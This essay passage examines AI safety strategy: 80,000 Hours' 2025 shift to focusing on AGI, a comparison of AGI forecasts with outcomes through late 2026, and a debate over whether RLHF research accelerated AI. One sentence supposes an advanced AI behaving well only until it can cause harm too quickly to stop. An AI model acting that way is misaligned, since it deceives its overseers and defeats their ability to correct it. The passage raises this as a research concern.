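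She had felt a sense of emergency since 2008, when by her estimate only about twenty people worked on AI risk, most of them part-time, so that feeling can't explain why the mission changed in 2016. Funding may have contributed to the change. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI. The new mission was probably closer to what these donors already thought they were funding.

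### Two decisions in 2023

In February 2023 Holden Karnofsky announced that he would take leave from running Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety, beginning with safety standards for AI companies. He cited his serious concern that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade. He thought this less likely than not, but too likely for comfort. He also said he had always wanted to help build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely, so he might have left eventually anyway. In 2025 he joined Anthropic.

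80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice to people who want to do good, restarted its headhunting service in 2023 after pausing it in January 2021. In a review of this period, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that its staff had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. A headhunter can fill a job within months, while an article that impresses a first-year student may take a decade to have much effect.

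This is a good example of a forecast changing a plan, because the organisation explained why an earlier date favoured this programme over others. Its other reasons were that it knew more potential candidates than before and that there were more jobs to fill in AI safety, policy and security.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a much bigger change in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, by its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025). From then on, the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

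80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this view on the speed of recent progress and on how fast money, computing power and other inputs to AI were growing. Its other main reason for focusing on AI was that laws and norms for the technology were still unsettled, so people who started soon could help shape them. It also said it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI properly alongside everything else.

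The change affected each programme differently. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so they had less to change. The podcast had covered many subjects and would now concentrate on AI. The job board would be more selective about jobs outside AI but still list some, since listing a job in global health hardly slows the search for AI jobs. An article about global health, by contrast, takes weeks that a writer could have spent on AI, so readers could expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Some readers understood that about 80% of new podcast episodes and other content would be about AGI.

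These limits left some room for other topics. Staff were to ask how much a piece of work would help AI go better, even if it wasn't mainly about AI. Work on engineered pandemics could qualify, for example, because AI may make them easier to cause. The organisation also kept its older articles and recordings online, though it might promote them less. It still didn't think that everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI.

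### What the 2025 belief added

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its later belief that AGI might come by 2030 helps explain why it stopped spreading its new work across several problems, but can't explain the ranking. An adviser who ranks AI first but expects AGI in 2060 can still write about pandemics this year and AI the next. If AGI may be five years away, a year spent on pandemics uses up a fifth of the time that may be left.

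In the discussion below the announcement, a staff member similarly wrote that the organisation could concentrate on AI and the possibility of a short timeline, or cover more problems and "take less of a stance on timelines". The staff member also wrote that the website didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI had become.

Timelines do less to explain why this happened in 2025. Staff at 80,000 Hours had already acted on shorter timelines in 2023, when they restarted headhunting. But the organisation had only interim leadership that year, because its previous chief executive had left to run its parent charity after the collapse of FTX, whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism. Bowerman took over in January 2024, and the organisation said it was not stable enough to develop a new strategy until then. If it had found a permanent chief executive sooner, it might well have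 made the change sooner, with the same beliefs about AI.

### The loss of a neutral adviser

The main objection was that effective altruism would lose its best-known source of career advice on many different problems. A commenter called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work as a separate organisation with a new name, and to keep at least a small version of the old service under the existing name. A newcomer offering general career advice would find it very hard to reproduce the refinement, search rankings and public trust that 80,000 Hours had built up over thirteen years.

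Rocky also argued that the change might be a mistake even for someone who expected AGI in five years. Such a person should want experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, including experts who don't believe the forecast. A general adviser could help those sceptics find good jobs without first persuading them about AI.

The staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it would still have to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, which it wanted to reflect its beliefs. Refusing to focus on AI also had a drawback, since 80,000 Hours would miss people who cared about AI but had never been interested in effective altruism. The staff member accepted that the gap was real and said 80,000 Hours hoped others would fill it, pointing to two other careers advisers, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

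The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* presented the movement's turn to AI as a declaration that the search for the best way to do good was over. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, disagreed. She said the organisation had always needed a measurable stand-in for doing good. It used to count career changes in general, and now it would aim for careers that help AGI go well. People still had to choose among very different problems within AI, and Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing the dangers of AI-assisted coups, mistreatment of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment.

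Koehler's answer shows that the staff still compared problems, but over a much smaller range. They no longer investigated whether a given reader would do more good in animal welfare than in AI policy, the kind of question a cause-neutral adviser was useful for.

Others complained about how the decision was made. A student who used 80,000 Hours' material to introduce newcomers to effective altruism had seen no public consultation or warning. The student said notice would have given groups like Probably Good time to prepare and let university courses check that the pages they relied on were staying. One reader replied that notice would mostly have made the news less of a shock, since an independent organisation should do what it thinks best. Another thought the announcement only made official a preference for AI that had shaped the movement for years, and that newcomers were better off knowing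 about it, a view the student came to share in part.

80,000 Hours said it published the new strategy so that others could assess it and adjust their own plans. Publishing it helped other organisations respond to the decision but gave them no chance to influence it.

### Conditions for turning back

When it announced the change, 80,000 Hours said it would need fairly strong evidence to abandon the new approach. It planned to identify warning signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about where AI was heading or how much good its work was doing, and to revisit its goals after 2025. It did not name a specific threshold.

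One reader asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if, for example, annual investment in AI fell below a stated sum or AI models failed to reach a stated score on some test by 2030. The reader left the numbers blank for the organisation to fill in. Such a commitment could make people who cared about other problems more confident that a temporary emergency wouldn't permanently change the movement.

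A commitment like this would guard against staff becoming reluctant to hear that the emergency is over. The longer an organisation works on one problem, the more of its staff it has hired for their interest in that problem, and the stronger that reluctance becomes. By 2026, 80,000 Hours listed a "fast, innovative, AI-focused internal culture" among its values. Keeping its older articles online preserves only part of what it would need to return to its earlier priorities, because the articles will go out of date if nobody revises them.

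But good conditions are hard to choose. The simplest, that AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, would be a poor one because 80,000 Hours never said that AGI by 2030 was more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI before 2030, 35% between 2030 and 2035, and 40% later or never. If 2030 passes without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance of AGI in the next five years is 35 / (35 + 40), or about 47%, compared with the original 25% for the years before 2030. On these invented numbers, AGI would be more urgent in 2030 than when the forecaster started, yet a promise tied to that date would require the organisation to move away from AI just then.

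The reader's suggestions avoid most of this problem because they depend on evidence that AI progress has slowed. But they could still be triggered by accident. Companies might invest less because AI had become cheaper to build, and a model might fail one test while doing dangerous things that the test didn't measure. Requiring two or three conditions to hold at once, with a date for reviewing them, would make this less likely.

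Even a well-chosen condition might not lead 80,000 Hours to fully reverse its shift toward AI. It had ranked AI first for nine years before it adopted the new strategy, so if its timelines lengthened, it would probably do more work on other problems while still ranking AI first. 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote in its May 2026 strategy that its activities would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but again gave no threshold.

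### The forecast moves and the strategy stays

In the second half of 2025, many forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI later. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" in its website announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, and explained the edit in a note. The organisation still considered AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thought it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and gave neither period a probability above 50%.

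The strategy stayed the same. In the May 2026 document, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI able to do most economically valuable intellectual work was likely by 2040 and might come much sooner. It added that it had chosen a cautious date to avoid frequent edits, and that readers shouldn't take the date as the staff's current forecast. The change from 2030 to 2040 is therefore not evidence that the organisation's timelines had lengthened by ten years.

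It was reasonable to keep the strategy after a small change in the forecast. If laws and norms for AI are being settled now, an organisation that expects AGI in 2033 has nearly as much reason to hurry as one that expects it in 2029. Some prominent forecasts had also moved earlier again by November 2026, so an organisation that had reversed course in January would have had to reconsider. But the episode also shows how much the forecast could change without affecting the strategy. The shift may not have started without the possibility of AGI by 2030, but it continued when the expected date moved somewhat later.

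80,000 Hours' career advice depended less on a single date for AGI. In May 2026 its co-founder Benjamin Todd, who had written a new edition of its career guide, described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a senior official can do a lot within three years, while a new graduate may have far more influence after ten years of building skills.

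### Results so far

80,000 Hours warned that its first review after the shift was more positive than usual, because it had kept the review short and problems take longer to explain. Video was the clearest success in the review. By the time it was written, a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario had more than five million views, and people had already spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. But views are a weak measure of a careers organisation's success, and its staff acknowledged that podcast listeners on YouTube might be less engaged than those elsewhere.

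Headhunting results are closer to what the organisation wants to achieve. Since 2023 it had done 491 searches and knew of 24 hires in which a search had made some difference, about one for every twenty searches. It cut the staff time per search from two to five hours to as little as five minutes by using a language model to list candidates, and completed a record 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025. It didn't yet know whether the automated lists were as good. By the end of the year it was shifting effort back to searches done by people with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent searches for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones.

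80,000 Hours had mixed results in the second half of 2025. According to its *Half-year update*, it surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. Employers were as satisfied with the board as in 2024, but it was sending them more weak candidates. The board missed its target for clicks while its team worked on other features, and website visits fell, mainly because 80,000 Hours had cut its advertising. It made the cut because the adverts weren't attracting enough promising people for the money, a reason that has little to do with AGI.

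These figures are not enough to determine whether the new strategy did more good than the old one would have. That would require knowing how many people moved into useful AI work because of the change, and how many would have gone into other important fields if 80,000 Hours had kept researching them. 80,000 Hours now promises an update every six months, but in September 2026 the latest entry in its *Organisational reviews* still covered the end of 2025.

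### The rest of the movement

A change at 80,000 Hours affects effective altruism more than a change at most organisations of its size. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other influence. Koehler guessed that the new focus would at least slightly reduce the number of people the organisation brings into the movement. She had dropped an update of its guide to building effective altruism in order to work on AI.

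So far the movement doesn't appear to have shrunk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, reported in the *EA Organization Updates thread* (2026) that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. This figure doesn't measure which problems those people cared about.

Some people in the movement had already considered recruiting for particular problems instead of for effective altruism as a whole. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that most of one group's answers fell between 6 and 8 on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant recruiting only for particular problems. The group also agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism should replace one of its three annual conferences with one about AI or existential risk. The main argument was that everyone would learn something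 from the change, which is a good reason to try it whether AGI is near or far.

The movement's money was less concentrated on AI than its career advice was. A rough outside projection of Coefficient Giving's AI grants suggests that AI safety received about a tenth of the money the funder directed in 2025. Even if the true share was three times as high, most of the money went elsewhere. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes for funders, planned to expand a new AI strategy team in 2026 while continuing those comparisons.

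80,000 Hours also still covers some subjects other than AI. In November 2026, its website listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the world's core problems, and eight of the seventeen career paths in its main menu were outside its AI group.

It is hard to say how much of the movement's turn to AI came from shorter timelines, because FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The soul of EA is in trouble* mentions that organisations may have wanted to distance themselves from the movement's past after FTX, which could have led them to turn to AI whatever they believed about AGI. Koehler thought short timelines had at least changed how people in the movement behaved, because they felt they had less time to debate what does the most good and more need to act while unsure. She found it reasonable to be sad about this, but thought effective altruism had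 always been about doing good as well as discussing it.

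## How the expected dates compare with what happened

It is too early to judge most of the dates that influenced AI safety, including 80,000 Hours' view that AGI was plausible by 2030. By December 2026, though, it is possible to check forecasts about test scores, spending, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can do. Most forecasters underestimated these.

| Belief | Where it stood in December 2026 |
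|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001: the Singularity around 2008, or by 2020 | Wrong |
| Karnofsky, 2016: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Open until 2036 |
| Anthropic's founders: models will keep improving with scale | Right so far |
| Cotra, 2020: a median of about 2050 for transformative AI | Open, but probably too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025: AGI plausible by 2030 | Open |

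Karnofsky's forecast will be hard to score even in 2036. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, that wouldn't prove him wrong, because he never said it would probably arrive by that date.

### Test scores, revenue and mathematics

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts he had published in 2025 with other people's forecasts and with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

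| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
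| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

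Todd blames his own errors on two mistakes. He guessed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to its older trend. He also misjudged how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a system with a very low score can need only a few more improvements of that size to reach a high one.

These misses are less independent than they look, because most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would last. Someone who was wrong about that was wrong about nearly everything in the table. Todd also chose which forecasts to score. Most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters because Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI requires an effect of that kind.

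### The superforecasters of 2022

An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts about AI progress, energy technology and various catastrophes. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

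| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so the superforecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple rule that extended past trends.

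The forecasters did especially badly on the cost of training. They predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, which looks far too low given that a leading model already cost very roughly $100 million in 2023, even if some of that went on things other than compute. Those who gave low answers had argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that companies were cutting back. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the forecasters submitted their final answers, but hardly anyone outside the company knew. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* treats the errors for 2024 and 2030 as a reason to basically ignore the group's spending forecasts for later years.

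One question asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. A forecaster who gives early AGI a very low probability can therefore lose far more credibility than they can gain.

### How long a task AI can complete

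METR, the evaluation group, measures AI by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was about seven months for the period since 2019 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, 2026). At that rate, the longest time horizon would now be roughly seven hours.

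Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. With a month of the year left, the forecast looks fairly accurate, but the comparison is rough because METR has since changed the tasks.

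The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

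A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for 27 hours. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin passes on METR's rule of thumb that models always complete about a third of tasks at the 50% level, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. METR also times people who are new to the software they are working on, and an employee who knew it well might be several times faster.

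Judgement is weaker still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. In Stockholm, a company put an AI system in charge of a café. The system hired two baristas and got through the Swedish paperwork, but it ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too. But someone whose definition of AGI includes running a small business can accept every METR measurement and still think AGI is years away.

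### Forecasts that came too early

The forecasts that attract the most attention have done worse. Of 12 well-known predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), five had come due by August 2026 and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The site picks the best-known predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its record isn't a fair sample.

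Its list of misses includes Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By mid-2026, Anthropic said Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code. That roughly fits Todd's rule about company leaders, but the figure covers only Anthropic, which builds the tool and uses it more than almost anyone.

Amodei's more important date hasn't passed yet. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls him saying in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two to three years, or by early 2028 at the latest.

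Yudkowsky has bet on an even worse outcome, that unaligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if that hadn't happened by then. Without interest, he would break even if the outcome had a 50% chance. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. Someone with a good use for the money might take it even if they thought the outcome much less likely than 50%, so the bet is weaker evidence about his timelines than people tend to assume.

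### *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*

Two scenarios made enough detailed predictions to be worth grading one by one. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure gives each category equal weight, which they chose because nearly half of the individual predictions were about compute. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%.

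Later data raised the estimate, and by August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant rate in that range, this would happen between about May 2027 and the end of the year. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. By then Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, by Todd's figures. The leading American companies were also closer together than the authors had imagined, at most about two months apart instead of three to nine.

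*Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". That forecast is still unresolved. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three. Nathan Delisle's audit of June 2025 found that the evidence roughly supported this pace, though individual models were above or below the trend by a factor of up to about three. Investment has grown faster than Aschenbrenner predicted.

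Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting models that anyone can download to fall behind because American companies would keep their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026, the best Chinese models of this kind were only three to six months behind. The very best models are still private, but a few months isn't much of a lead, and Aschenbrenner wanted the companies' secrets locked down to give the United States a lasting one.

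### The swings of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, many people came to believe that AGI was close because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is usually more cautious than his rivals, said AGI was probably three to five years away.

In the second half of the year, expected dates moved later again. Wiblin gives several reasons. People had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make them better at messier work such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from running models for longer on each problem, and the world didn't have enough chips to increase that time a hundredfold again. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts,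 the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

Some forecasters had expected a jump that did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025. Instead, he saw the time horizon double about every 135 days, which was faster than in earlier years but not dramatically so.

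Wiblin now calls his account of all this perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. When it came out in February 2026, programmers had spent two months discovering that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do substantial projects on its own. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" (AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of the main arguments for expecting later dates also weakened, since an analysis by Redwood Research found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person for the tasks it completed. Wiblin moved his own dates about a year earlier.

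He recorded that second account in July, and some of it is also out of date. He was a little surprised then that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, but the Navier–Stokes result came two months later.

The forecasts changed most sharply in November. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. In November, all three expected that 2027 would bring an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff, which is a higher standard than the automated coder.

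Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. Lifland and colleagues point out that this would put the speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November.

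It may be right, but outsiders can't check it. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Jessica Taylor complained in 2019 about AGI forecasts that rested on private reasons, though this time METR, an outside group, has at least seen the evidence.

The measured pace of progress changed much less than people's expectations did. Epoch AI's index of model abilities began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and stayed near that rate through late 2025, when people had become pessimistic about progress. People could reasonably change their minds, because a steady trend doesn't show whether whatever drives it is about to run out. But an organisation that rewrote its plans each time expectations shifted would have done so three times in two years.

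### Being right about progress and being right about strategy

The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 2022 questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence because only 38 questions had resolved, but so far neither the worried forecasters nor the calm ones can cite a better record as a reason to trust their advice.

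A strategy also depends on beliefs unrelated to dates. MIRI's 2017 decision to take early AGI more seriously now looks sound, but the research it then pursued largely failed. Aschenbrenner was right about compute and investment, but his advice about secrecy also depended on rivals falling behind.

Yudkowsky's forecast for 2008 was badly wrong, but that doesn't count against his decision in 2002 to stop hurrying to build AI, because that decision didn't depend on a date.

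The companies also helped make their own forecasts come true. Amodei's group predicted that larger models would keep getting better, then built them, and their success persuaded others to spend more. The accuracy of their forecast is good evidence that they understood the technology, but it doesn't settle whether they should have built it.

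## Did the changes of priority pay off?

People judge past decisions by what the decision-makers knew at the time, by how things turned out, or by what would have happened otherwise, and the answers can conflict. Suppose a funder in 2017 pays for a tool that lets researchers see inside a neural network. The tool has a 10% chance of working and would then be worth thirty times its cost, so on average the grant returns three times the money. If the tool fails, the grant was a good decision given what the funder knew, even though it turned out badly. If the tool works but a company releases a nearly identical one a month later, the decision was good and turned out well, but the grant only gave researchers such a tool a month earlier.

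RLHF is the best test case for whether the field's changes of priority did any good. Safety researchers developed it, AI companies built products with it, and people on both sides of the argument over whether it helped have explained their reasoning in detail.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected RLHF to be enough by itself, because people would struggle to judge what a very capable system was doing, and such a system might behave well only until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he thought researchers had to build the simple version before they could learn where it fails. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to assumed that training on human judgements would cost too much to be practical,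 so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He also argued that more ambitious methods such as debate rely on expensive human judgements too, and need much of the same engineering.

Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realized what it could do. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He guessed that this work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

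### Whether ChatGPT needed it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited at least half of that to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

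Two of OpenAI's earlier models provide a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model, as in RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One commenter had tried conversing with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the models.

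Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to support Habryka's view. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and some of its replies were so unhinged that Habryka considered the product commercially unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it kept repeating itself as earlier models without RLHF had not.

Another commenter suggested that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones, which would explain most of this. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about bad answers, so a method that barely changes average quality can still determine whether the company has a product to sell.

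The debate was still going in 2024, when Gwern reported that people often criticised safety research for making chatbots so useful. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the fullest version of the criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). He quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that DeepMind's raw language models weren't very compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Ngo's other main piece of evidence is weaker. He writes that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a model over a hundred times larger that had learned by imitation. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that preference over the original GPT-3, which had received neither RLHF nor imitation training, so the result can't separate the effects of the two.

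### Whether someone else would have done it

Habryka said that Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI, was the only company besides OpenAI with its own RLHF programme, though DeepMind had also used RLHF to build a chatbot called Sparrow. Ngo reports that Geoffrey Irving led the Sparrow work, and Irving had earlier started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models. All three programmes therefore came from one small circle of people concerned about safety, so they aren't evidence that anyone outside it would have done the same. Hassabis also said he had expected Sparrow's method to fail because it seemed too easy.

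Someone who had worked on RLHF replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF removed a commercial obstacle. The basic idea of RLHF predated the safety researchers' work, so it was unlikely to stay unused for long. Safety researchers probably brought its use forward by months or years, but nobody has good evidence for a more precise figure.

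As Christiano and Habryka went through the numbers, they found they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. The table shows their guesses, along with Greenblatt's guess about a much larger group of people.

| Who guessed | What sped AI up | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
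| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Greenblatt | People with EA motives who worked at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |

These guesses allow a rough comparison of what the field lost and gained from RLHF. The field had about 600 technical researchers in 2025. A field of that size loses about 185 person-years of work if AI arrives 16 weeks sooner (Habryka's figure) and about 7 if it arrives four days sooner (Christiano's). To justify the work on RLHF, it needs to have taught the field a lot on Habryka's figure but very little on Christiano's.

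Both men made their guesses about ChatGPT in early 2023, before spending on AI grew enormously. Ngo quotes a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT started that boom, even Habryka's guess may be too low. But Christiano thought the public would have caught up with the technology soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. If he was right, ChatGPT made the boom start only a few months earlier.

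Habryka also worried about Microsoft and Google joining the race. He considered them less careful than the existing AGI companies, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to AI. One reader thought their involvement might make regulation easier, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

### The larger models that RLHF needed

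Comparing RLHF with imitation may miss most of the effect. Human feedback worked poorly on weak language models, which gave safety researchers a reason to want stronger ones. Ngo quotes a 2019 interview in which Dario Amodei said OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that the team decided to make language models stronger after struggling to get them to obey instructions.

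Irving moved to DeepMind, which had paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. He argued that text contains much of what people know about the physical world, and in 2020 he helped start the company's first large language model. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, his arrival was the deciding factor. This is direct evidence that a safety researcher helped a major competitor start building large language models sooner, though Google would surely have built them eventually.

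In a 2023 discussion, Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, so it would be unfair to blame him for all of this. Another participant doubted that RLHF had done much harm, but thought the best argument against the safety researchers was that they had helped train language models at all.

Christiano had argued that avoiding RLHF would make later progress more abrupt, and others, including Sam Altman, had made a similar argument about leaving hardware unused. Ngo objects that people used such arguments to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding. Speeding up every input leaves none to slow progress later. He adds that many of these researchers now think AI could soon improve itself through better software, without more chips. If they are right, using up the spare hardware did little to prevent a sudden jump, and the work these arguments were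 used to defend brought the jump closer.

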